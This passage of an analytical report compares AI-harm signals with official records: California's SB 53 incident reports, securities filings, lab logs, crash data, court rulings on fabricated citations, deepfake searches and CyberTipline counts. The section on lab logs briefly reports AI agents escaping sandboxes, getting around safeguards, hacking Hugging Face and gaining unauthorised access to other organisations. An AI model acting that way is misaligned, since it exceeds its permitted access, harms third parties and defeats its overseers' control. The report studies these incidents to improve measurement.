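A report can be brief. The law, as published by CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the state may share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that they are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. If there are only a few incidents,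 the summary may contain little detail about them.

In the first prominent case, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said that this did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Even a perfectly kept register under SB 53 could therefore have shown zero incidents while news coverage rose sharply. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but the public learned of this and similar incidents from voluntary disclosures, independent research, government testers and the hacked companies.

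The threshold may soon change. GovAI recommends that mandatory reports also cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A broader duty would produce a better record, but the number of reports would jump immediately, even if AI systems behaved no worse than before.

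New York and Illinois have also enacted reporting duties for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Adding up the states' reports would not be straightforward. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that no standards exist for AI incidents and that New York's law gives some of those involved an incentive to avoid reporting. Two developers with the same number of incidents could therefore file very different numbers of reports.

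### What companies tell their investors

Securities filings are one of the few mandatory company records that anyone can read. Companies listed in the US must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Two 2026 studies compared these filings with recorded AI incidents but looked for different things.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for the incidents themselves. They started with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 and could link 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident:

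| Strongest mention in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

As a check, they read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents that had seemed to have no specific disclosure and found no missed disclosures. Most of the few incidents that companies disclosed had cost them money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 least serious ones, but these counts are too small to show whether severity affects disclosure.

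Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed the types of risk involved in AI incidents. They combined three incident databases, including the AIID and AIM, and used language models to sort incidents and passages from filings into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had the company's filings from before and after. In 950 of these, the company did not disclose the incident's type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7 percent.

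The first study counts 98 percent of incidents as undisclosed, while the second counts half. Most of the difference comes from how the studies treat general warnings. The second can count a sentence saying that a company's AI might produce inaccurate answers as disclosure, while the first requires a reference to the event or its legal consequences.

General warnings have also become much more common. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, incidents of a type that the company had disclosed rose 3.5 times, from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in the first half of 2026. Incidents of undisclosed types stayed between about 25 and 35 a quarter, so the total only roughly doubled. Much of the rise in incidents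 of disclosed types therefore came from companies' wording. This record became more sensitive as AI became a fashionable subject, which is the opposite of novelty decay.

The filings also rarely cover harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They disclosed the risk type for only 2 percent of these harms, compared with 67 percent of system failures. Private companies don't appear in the filings, although Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Because both studies start from databases built largely from news reports, neither can measure how much harm the press has missed.

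### What the AI labs found in their own logs

The labs' own logs give some idea of how many incidents the public doesn't see. *Scoop*, an Axios article by Mills (September 2026), reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included getting around safeguards, hijacking websites and escaping from sandboxes, the closed environments in which labs test models. Many of the incidents were not yet public. By comparison, the AIID contained 1,597 incidents at the end of July, covering all kinds of AI and all companies.

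The internal count includes failed attempts, and some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone, so many would not qualify as AI incidents under the OECD's definition. The internal count therefore doesn't show that the public record misses more than nine tenths of AI harm.

The number also depends on how much testing the labs do. Mills cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs, on tasks it could not solve any other way. At that rate, a lab would record 1,500 attempts in 100,000 runs and 4,500 in 300,000. The labs know how many tests they ran and can calculate a rate, but a headline about tens of thousands of incidents does not include one.

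The number of incidents a lab finds also depends on where it looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged in the first. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious, which suggests that the count of severe incidents is fairly complete, at least if Claude is good at recognising them. Milder incidents are more numerous and harder to define, so their count probably depends more on the search.

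OpenAI's review was larger. The company alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents (Reuters, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, 2026) and was going through about 50 petabytes of data (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*, 2026). Forlini (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026) reported that the company did not discover or disclose two of the incidents it rated "critical" until months after they happened. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a surge in autumn 2026 partly because of the review.

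When labs do publish, they choose what to include. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved and gives less detail than usual, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems. Outsiders therefore can't easily match these cases with other records, and they lack the information needed to work out causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, and recommends that developers keep activity logs for investigators.

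### When a record can serve as ground truth

These questions help to decide whether a record is good enough to test an attention signal:

1. Would the event have entered the record if no journalist had covered it?
2. Have the legal threshold, the reporting form and the effort put into searching stayed the same? If not, is the date of each change known, so that the periods before and after can be analysed separately?
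3. Is there an independent estimate of the share of events recorded, from at least two different years?
4. Does the record cover the same kind of harm, in the same place and period, as the attention signal?
5. If the aim is to measure how dangerous a system is, is there also a measure of exposure?

The studies of securities filings fail on the first question, and the labs' internal counts fail on the second. Fraud complaints can pass the first, but only repeated surveys can settle the third. California's crash reports are better than most AI records because companies must report collisions whether or not they make the news, as well as the miles their test cars drive.

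## Self-driving car crashes and false court citations compared with official records

Self-driving car crashes and court filings that cite invented cases are among the few AI harms that appear in official records, because companies must report the crashes and judges write about the citations in their rulings. Researchers have compared the AI Incident Database (AIID) with crash reports. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for false citations, although the raw figures exist.

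### The AIID and California's collision reports

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and its total mileage once a year. Companies that fail to report face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these reports with the AIID's entries on self-driving cars, which cover 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 and are based on 565 news reports. In the period that both records cover, which starts in January 2019, the AIID has between 0 and 4 incidents a month and the state has up to 22 collisions.

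The two series were barely correlated (0.123). News can lag behind events, so the researchers also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind, and no shift gave a statistically significant correlation. Even at 0.199, collisions would account for only about 4 percent of the monthly variation in incidents (0.199² ≈ 0.04).

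The researchers then sorted each month of both series into one of six phases, which run from no known incidents through rapid growth to rare and under control. The phase depends on how high the count is and whether it has been rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

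κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.056 ÷ 0.903 ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

The test itself makes low agreement likely. The AIID has no incidents in 54 percent of the months, which puts those months in the first phase, and the state's series is never in that phase. The two could therefore agree in at most 46 percent of months. In the 39 months when the AIID did have an incident, the phases matched 13 times, which is a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth by chance. This is better than the overall figure suggests but still poor.

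An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts in the level of a series found five in the collision data and three in the AIID incident data. Two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The other three collision shifts, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, had no match in the AIID. The researchers think these shifts reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of General Motors' subsidiary Cruise.

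Cruise is the clearest example of the two records diverging. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. Cruise had been one of the state's two main sources of collisions, and its reported collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. This drop did not show up in the AIID count, where incidents were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to a burst of media coverage.

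### Why the mismatch does not prove fading interest

The incident series is so sparse that it would match the collisions badly even if the press never lost interest. Suppose there are ten collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of five, and each has an 8 percent chance of becoming an AIID incident. The chance never changes, so there is no novelty decay. If p is that chance, m the average and s the standard deviation, the expected correlation is

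r = ps ÷ √(p(1 − p)m + p²s²) = 0.4 ÷ √(0.736 + 0.16) ≈ 0.42

These figures are invented but close to the real averages. Even if every incident had the same chance of being reported, a news-based count would therefore have a correlation of about 0.4, not 1. The actual correlation is lower, and with 85 months of data its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.33, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

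Differences in scope are probably part of the explanation. The state counts collisions of cars under test in California. The AIID series also includes incidents elsewhere and cars with driver assistance, such as Teslas, which a human must supervise. Only three of the 75 incidents are rated above "minor" in severity, and two of those were not collisions of test cars. One involved the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, and the other was a dispute over how Tesla had described its driver assistance.

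The researchers count 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but that span has only 74. Their percentages fit 85 months, so the dates may be wrong rather than the calculations. If the extra 11 months come after February 2025, where the incident series ends, the researchers would have counted them as months without incidents, which would have weakened the correlation.

A news-based count might still track serious crashes better than minor ones. The severity ratings can't show whether this is true, because they measure an incident's impact on national security. None of the 75 incidents, which include fatal crashes, has the highest rating.

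A single correlation for the whole period can't reveal novelty decay, which would appear as a rise in the number of collisions per AIID incident. There were roughly a dozen collisions per incident overall. A rise from 5 at the start to 20 at the end would suggest fading interest, but the published results do not include this ratio for separate years. The researchers also assumed that bursts of news about self-driving cars are too short to bias the series, so they did not correct it for media attention.

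### What the mileage adds

The researchers used California's mileage reports to try to separate growth in danger from growth in driving. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles, and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles.

The monthly number of incidents was almost flat over those four years, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. That adds up to about 1.1 per million miles over the whole period, which would be large compared with the average of 1.67. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, a trend at least this strong would have appeared more than a quarter of the time. The researchers conclude that the number of incidents is explained by growing deployment rather than increasing danger, which is consistent with the data but can't be established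 from them.

Even a significant fall would be ambiguous, because the rate has two parts:

incidents per mile = collisions per mile × incidents per collision

The researchers divided AIID incidents by miles driven, so the falling rate could mean that the cars became safer, that journalists lost interest, or both. Dividing the state's own collision count by the same miles would show whether the cars became safer. Novelty decay would appear as a fall in incidents per collision, which measures how likely a collision is to reach the AIID.

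The same uncertainty applies to the whole decade. In another of the paper's models, incidents rose by an estimated 44 percent about every three years, or about 3.5-fold between 2014 and 2025, while deployment grew roughly a hundredfold. Incidents per car on the road therefore fell sharply. Fading interest probably explains some of that drop, but better driving could explain much of it.

The mileage has gaps too. It comes from companies' annual testing reports, so any commercial trips missing from those reports would make the rate look too high, and the error would increase as paid services grew. All of the miles were driven in California, but some of the 39 incidents happened elsewhere.

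### Reading the entries instead of counting them

The researchers accept that the count fails, but they argue that an expert who reads the entries can still learn something from them. They demonstrate this without using the state's data. First they set aside the Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising, and a few small test deployments outside California. Then they look for events that show a change in how many cars are on the road:

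- In February 2016, a collision between a Waymo car and a bus marks the arrival of the risk in California.
- In June 2022, a Cruise crash with several injuries shows that a second large company is now operating there.
- In October 2023, the dragged pedestrian marks Cruise's exit.

According to the researchers, this reading finds two of the most important shifts in the collision data.

The demonstration is less convincing than a real test because the researchers already knew the industry's history and had seen the collision data. A fair test would ask experts without that knowledge to date the changes using the entries. The method also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that risk depends mainly on miles driven. As the researchers acknowledge, this means it can identify changes in deployment but not in safety. It would work poorly for deepfakes, whose makers are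 mostly anonymous and do not announce when they start or stop.

### Federal crash reports

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports from the whole country. They cover automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving under some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) compares them with the earlier version:

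| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a death, hospital treatment or an injured or struck pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Minor crashes of automated cars | Report all of them | Report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the car hit something or if no other vehicle was involved |
| Crashes involving several companies | Each company may have to report | One report is usually enough |

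The second and third changes reduce the number of reports even if the number of crashes stays the same. A chart that runs through June 2025 without a break would therefore make the cars look safer than they were. NHTSA publishes the data from before and after the change in separate files. It also warns that the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may report the same crash. The advocacy group Consumer Reports objected that the new version drops some reports and does little about companies that underreport (Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*).

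Federal reports also depend partly on the news. A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, and the order's definition of notice includes media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits. This matters little for robotaxis, because NHTSA expects their operators to monitor all crashes. But a carmaker may not hear about a crash involving a privately owned car with driver assistance unless the owner complains or a newspaper covers it. For those cars, fading press interest could lower the official count as well.

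NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on crashes of automated cars and 3,704 on driver assistance, although it calls the second figure a high estimate. The first figure is about 1,350 reports every three months. By comparison, Atherton lists seven new AIID entries from February to April 2026 under physical-world failures, a category that also covers buses, delivery robots and medical devices. Self-driving cars' falling share of AI incidents doesn't mean they have stopped crashing.

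The federal count still doesn't measure danger, because the order does not require companies to report mileage. California's figures in the AIID comparison stop in November 2024, so they can't be used to calculate crash rates for the robotaxis of 2025 and 2026. Analysts have to get mileage from other sources, such as the safety reports that operators publish.

### Mata v. Avianca and the rulings that followed

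In February 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and Avianca's lawyers noticed that the resulting brief cited at least six cases that did not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel called the situation "unprecedented" in an order of 4 May 2023 and fined Mata's lawyers $5,000 on 22 June, according to the encyclopedia article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

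The case made news around the world. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 541* collects 58 reports. Most appeared when the lawyer's use of ChatGPT became public, and judging by their headlines, only three cover the fine. Coverage of a single story ordinarily fades this way, and here it faded before courts had seen more than a few such cases.

The fullest count of later cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a false citation. It leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions at Charlotin's discretion. These are its published totals:

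| Date | Cases | Added per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | 129 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 6 May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.4 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The first total comes from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, the second from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and the latest from the legal software company Vaquill (2026). The dates of the first three are approximate. The pace of additions roughly doubled between 2025 and early 2026, then levelled off at about five a day. The total therefore keeps reaching new highs, although the problem may no longer be accelerating, at least in court records. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) describes an "explosion" of cases but covers only the period up to mid-December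 2025.

About 90 percent of the 712 rulings recorded by December 2025 dated from that year, leaving around 70 for 2023 and 2024 together. Anyone who gauged the problem by coverage of Mata would have placed its peak in the early summer of 2023, before nearly all of the recorded cases. The publicity does not seem to have prevented later cases. The programmer Simon Willison had expected the story to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called that assumption naive.

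Searches may have followed a similar course, but there seems to be no published comparison of the search index with the number of rulings. Such a comparison would need search terms beyond "Mata v. Avianca", because searches for that name measure interest in one lawsuit and many probably come from law students.

### More false citations or better detection

A false citation enters Charlotin's database only after someone checks it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin learns of the ruling. Each of these steps has probably become more likely since 2023.

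Judges now know what to look for, partly because of Mata. One of the 58 reports on the case is about another judge who began requiring lawyers to declare and check AI-generated text. Judges also seem willing to infer that AI was involved. On 6 May 2026, Charlotin listed the AI tool as "implied" in 42 of the 50 most recent rulings. Before ChatGPT, a judge might have blamed a non-existent case on carelessness. Checking has also become easier. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for it, and Charlotin has built an automated checker. Readers also send him cases, and more do so as the database becomes better known.

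A second tracker also shows growth, though the same changes in detection would affect it. The barrister Matthew Lee collects confirmed and suspected cases in the UK. His total was 76 on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and reached 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Nobody has measured how much of the growth comes from better detection. The database had about 35 rulings a year for 2023 and 2024, and about 640 for 2025. If the true number of false citations stayed the same, the chance of one leading to a recorded ruling must have risen about 18-fold, which means courts and the database together missed at least 94 percent of cases in the early years. That seems unlikely for lawsuits in which the other side has a strong motive to look up every citation, as Avianca's lawyers did. It is more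 plausible for small cases in which neither side has a lawyer, or for early rulings that nobody sent to Charlotin.

Use of AI has also grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. But the survey measured only whether they used AI at all, and most of the people in the database were representing themselves in court. A substantial part of the increase is probably real, if only because many more people now draft legal documents with a chatbot.

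The best way to find out would be to run the same citation checker on random samples of court filings from each year since 2022. The share with false citations would not depend on how alert the judges had been.

### Coverage per case

Coverage of the average ruling has almost certainly fallen since Mata. For every ruling in the database to get 58 reports, the press would have had to produce more than 126,000. But Mata was the first famous case, and comparing everything with it exaggerates the decline. It is fairer to compare cases with similar penalties, which the entries in AI Incident Database's *Judicial integrity* make possible for a handful:

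| Case | Penalty | Reports in the AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca, 2023 | $5,000 | 58 |
| Lawsuit against Walmart, 2025 | $5,000 | 11 |
| Coomer v. Lindell, 2025 | $6,000 | 26 |
| Lacey v. State Farm | $31,000 | 2 |

The Walmart case led to the same total fine as Mata but drew less than a fifth as many reports, although it involved Morgan & Morgan, a large law firm. Lacey v. State Farm had a penalty six times as high but drew only two reports. Lawyers for Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow, drew more attention than either, so a famous client can partly make up for a lack of novelty. Most of the other court cases on the AI Incident Database's page have between one and four reports. The database has a single report on sanctions by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, one of the highest courts in the country to deal with the problem.

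This looks like habituation, but the evidence is thin. The AIID's contributors may have stopped submitting every article about a familiar kind of case. The table also includes only cases that reached the AIID. Atherton lists ten new entries from February to April 2026 for failures in legal, journalistic and other formal documents, at most seven of them about court citations. Charlotin's database grew by about 480 rulings in a similar length of time.

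Later cases are also less newsworthy for reasons other than familiarity. Of the 50 most recent rulings as of 6 May 2026, 28 concerned people without a lawyer, and in 16 the only recorded outcome was a warning. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that most came from solo practices or small firms. Even in 2023, a warning to someone without a lawyer might not have made the news.

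Some coverage has moved from individual cases to the problem as a whole. Newspapers and legal magazines now write about the database and its creator, as Robert (2026) did in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* for the ABA Journal. One such article may cover hundreds of rulings. The OECD's *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2025), an entry in AIM, also groups several lawyers in California, New Jersey and elsewhere into one incident. The total number of articles about false citations could therefore be steady or rising while most rulings get no coverage of their own. Measuring the change would require sampling rulings from each year, matching them by penalty and type of litigant, and searching a news archive for each one.

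## Deepfakes, AI-enabled fraud and AI-made abuse imagery

People who make sexual deepfakes or clone voices to steal money try not to leave evidence, whereas a lawyer who cites an invented case leaves it in a court file. Many victims also keep quiet. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), shame, fear and confusion often prevent victims of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) from reporting it. Others never learn that AI was involved. Because there is so little direct evidence of misuse, researchers may be tempted to judge its extent by how often people search for it or read about it.

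### Who searches for "deepfake"

Searches for deepfakes are harder to interpret than searches for flu. Some people search for deepfakes in order to watch or make them, and that demand contributes to the harm, whereas a healthy person who looks up flu does not cause more flu. Searches by people who want to watch or make deepfakes are mixed in with those of curious readers and victims, and the mix changes over time.

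Suppose that in the month of a scandal, curious readers make 90,000 searches, people looking for sexual deepfakes make 10,000 and victims make 100. Two years later, these groups make 10,000, 20,000 and 200. Total searches have fallen by 70 percent, although the number of victims and the demand for deepfakes have both doubled.

The words people search for alongside "deepfake" give some idea of what they wanted. Tulga (2025), in *Deepfake Interest in South Korea*, collected Google Trends data on "deepfake" in South Korea from January 2017 to August 2024, along with the most common related search terms. Tulga then compiled lists of 87 words for sexual content, 63 for the technology (such as "app" and "software") and 59 for finding deepfakes (such as "website" and "Telegram"). A program put a search in a category if it contained a word from that category's list.

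By this method, 77.81 percent of the searches were about non-consensual sexual content, 14.09 percent were about making deepfakes and 8.09 percent were about where to find them. Within the sexual category, 61 percent were about South Korean celebrities and 16 percent about foreign ones, all of them women. Nearly half of all searches (0.78 × 0.61 ≈ 0.48) were therefore for sexual deepfakes of South Korean celebrities.

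Political deepfakes seemed to have little effect on searches. South Korea held two presidential and two legislative elections in those years, and Tulga saw no clear rise in searches around them. No politicians appeared among the most common related terms either, so Tulga did not compile a political word list. Tulga based the finding on the chart and the top terms, and did not measure a share for politics to compare with the 77.81 percent. That share can't have been large, however, because the three lists matched 98.4 percent of the terms.

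Almost none of the searches behind the same figure could have come from victims looking for help, but that doesn't mean there were few such victims. Google supplies only the more common related searches and shows rare ones as zero, so a victim's search for how to get a video removed would probably not appear. The 77.81 percent is therefore a share of popular searches, not of all searches about deepfakes.

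The keyword is another weakness. Tulga entered only the English word, believing that Google translates it into the local language. Google Trends covers several languages when a user selects a "topic", but a plain search term matches only what people typed. The study's code uses a plain term, so the index may leave out many people who typed the word in Korean script.

Tulga also acknowledges that the data do not show why people searched. Someone who has just read about a fake video of a singer may type the same words as someone who wants to watch it, so the share who were seeking the material could be well below 77.81 percent.

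Searches peaked in March 2018, when a deepfake of a K-pop singer circulated online. From April 2018 to August 2024, the monthly average stayed between 47 and 78 on Google's scale. Searches for COVID-19 declined much faster, falling below 20 percent of their peak within three months. Searches for deepfakes may have lasted because some people search repeatedly to watch them, rather than once out of curiosity. New targets may also sustain interest, since the most common related terms include NewJeans, a group that debuted four years after the peak.

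The mix of searches did change. Searches about how to make deepfakes overtook sexual ones in five separate months between 2018 and 2021. In 2021, when police arrested many people for distributing sexual deepfakes, "deepfake viewing punishment" became one of the year's most common search terms. Many of those searches presumably came from viewers who were afraid of being arrested. So a crackdown can raise the search index even if it reduces the harm.

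The series ends in August 2024, when South Korea faced a wave of deepfakes targeting students. Investigators found at least 500 victims at schools and universities within a week. Yet the search index for that month was no higher than 78, below its level six years earlier, when the target was one singer. Searches in Korean script might have followed a different pattern.

### Taylor Swift and Grok

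In January 2024, AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. Statista's *Interest in "Taylor Swift AI" on Google search* (2024) shows worldwide searches for that phrase rising sharply in the last week of the month. Google's scale always sets the peak at 100, and few people had reason to search for the phrase before that week, so the size of the jump is a poor measure of how many people searched. The chart ends on 31 January, while interest was still at its peak, so it can't show how long the spike lasted.

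A longer chart of this phrase would still show only how attention to one story faded. Testing for habituation would require comparing this spike with the spikes for later victims who were about as famous.

The large number of sexualised images that Grok produced from late December 2025 involved far more victims, most of them not famous. The Independent reported in *Criminals using AI to create 'frightening' number of child sexual abuse videos* that X restricted the chatbot's photo editing in January.

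Searches are a particularly poor measure of this kind of misuse. Grok is built into X, so users who wanted to undress someone in a photo did not have to search for a tool. Searches for "Grok" also come from people who used it for something else or had read about the scandal. A spike would show when the public noticed the misuse, which could be well after it started.

Visits to "undressing" sites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, are a more direct measure of use, because most visitors presumably want to use the tool. If visits hold steady for months after searches about a scandal have faded, the public has probably lost interest faster than the users have. But the Grok episode exposes a weakness in this measure. When a popular chatbot offers the same function, people may leave the specialised sites, so visits could fall while the number of images rises. After the chatbot's owner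 restricts it, some users may go back, so visits could rise even if the total number of images is falling. A reliable trend would require combining visits with the platforms' own counts of blocked and completed requests.

Besides the AIID's main record of the Grok images, Atherton lists a separate incident for sexualised images of a woman whose killing in Minneapolis was already in the news. A victim was evidently more likely to get her own entry if the press had another reason to write about her.

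### How training data became a flood of AI-made images

Public attention to AI-made child sexual abuse material can be compared with a large official record of reports. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports from the public and online platforms. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports linked to generative AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

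The last figure is 22 times the one before, but most of it came from a single company:

| AI-related reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, from scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Other companies, from training data | 12,000 |
| Users who made or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file with a text prompt to try to make it | 30,000 |
| Users who used AI on an existing abuse file without a prompt | 145,000 |
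| Other exploitation, such as through chats | 3,000 |
| AI involved in some way, but too little information to say how | 133,000 |

(Most of these figures are minimums and the totals are rounded, so the rows do not add up to exactly 1.5 million.)

Amazon had been comparing its AI training data with a database of known abuse images. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) adds that the company had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Many of the 1.1 million reports may therefore not have involved abuse material at all.

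The confusion began with the reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI" (Pfefferkorn, 2026, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*). Companies tick it for AI-made images, for text prompts that ask for such images, for uploads of old material to an AI tool and for old material in training data. Unless the company adds an explanation, these reports look the same.

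In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Its headline described AI-generated images as "flooding the internet". The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the newspaper soon issued a correction saying the number also included attempts to make such material. The correction did not mention training data, and the misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg published its findings in January 2026.

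During those six months, an analyst comparing news volume with the official record would have seen both rise sharply. The agreement would have meant little, because many of the articles were about the record, and an ambiguous checkbox had inflated both.

Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-made abuse material and that reports of it were few. The full-year figures suggest that this conclusion overcorrected. Excluding Amazon's reports, there were still about 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025. Of these, more than 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated material, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

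The growth since 2024 in reports from everyone other than Amazon depends on how many of that year's 67,000 reports were Amazon's. Its AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, but they may not all have had the box ticked. Reports from everyone else rose sixfold, from 67,000 to 400,000, if none of them did, and elevenfold, from about 36,000, if all of them did. Both increases are well short of 22-fold, but either would be very large for a single year.

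Both totals for 2025 are now in circulation. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) uses a figure from the child-safety institute Childlight that matches the total without Amazon. It also warns that the number of reports is not the number of victims or images. Someone who took the 2025 total from one article and the 2026 total from another could find a steep rise or fall that never happened.

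Even without Amazon's reports, the total depends heavily on one company. OpenAI filed 75,000 of the remaining 105,000 reports in the first half of 2025. That was about 80 times as many as a year earlier, according to Wired's estimate, which MediaPost cites. User growth can explain only part of that rise. Wider scanning and new ways to upload images probably explain some of the rest, and misuse per user may also have increased.

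A change in the law can have a similar effect. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) reports that platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. The REPORT Act made such reports mandatory between those years, and NCMEC attributes the rise directly to the law. The twelvefold increase therefore does not show that trafficking grew at the same rate. An older duty to report abuse material already covered AI-made images, so the REPORT Act does not explain their growth.

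The checkbox also misses a lot of AI-made material. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports as AI-generated. Companies had labelled just over 11,000, although the form had offered a label for individual files since October 2023. Company labels therefore err in both directions, so a count based on the staff's classification would be better to compare with searches.

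### Images that analysts have checked

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, avoids the checkbox problem because its analysts assess the material themselves. IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, an increase of 14 percent. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Subtracting the videos from the totals gives the number of still images:

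| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Total | about 7,040 | 8,029 | – |

(A dash marks a gap in the comparison.)

The number of still images fell by about 35 percent in 2025, so videos account for the whole increase. Two months earlier, the IWF's announcement *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) had put the rise in videos at 26,362 percent. The calculation is correct, but a percentage that starts from 13 videos is a poor measure of the overall trend. If analysts had happened to find 26 videos in 2024, the rise would have been about half as large.

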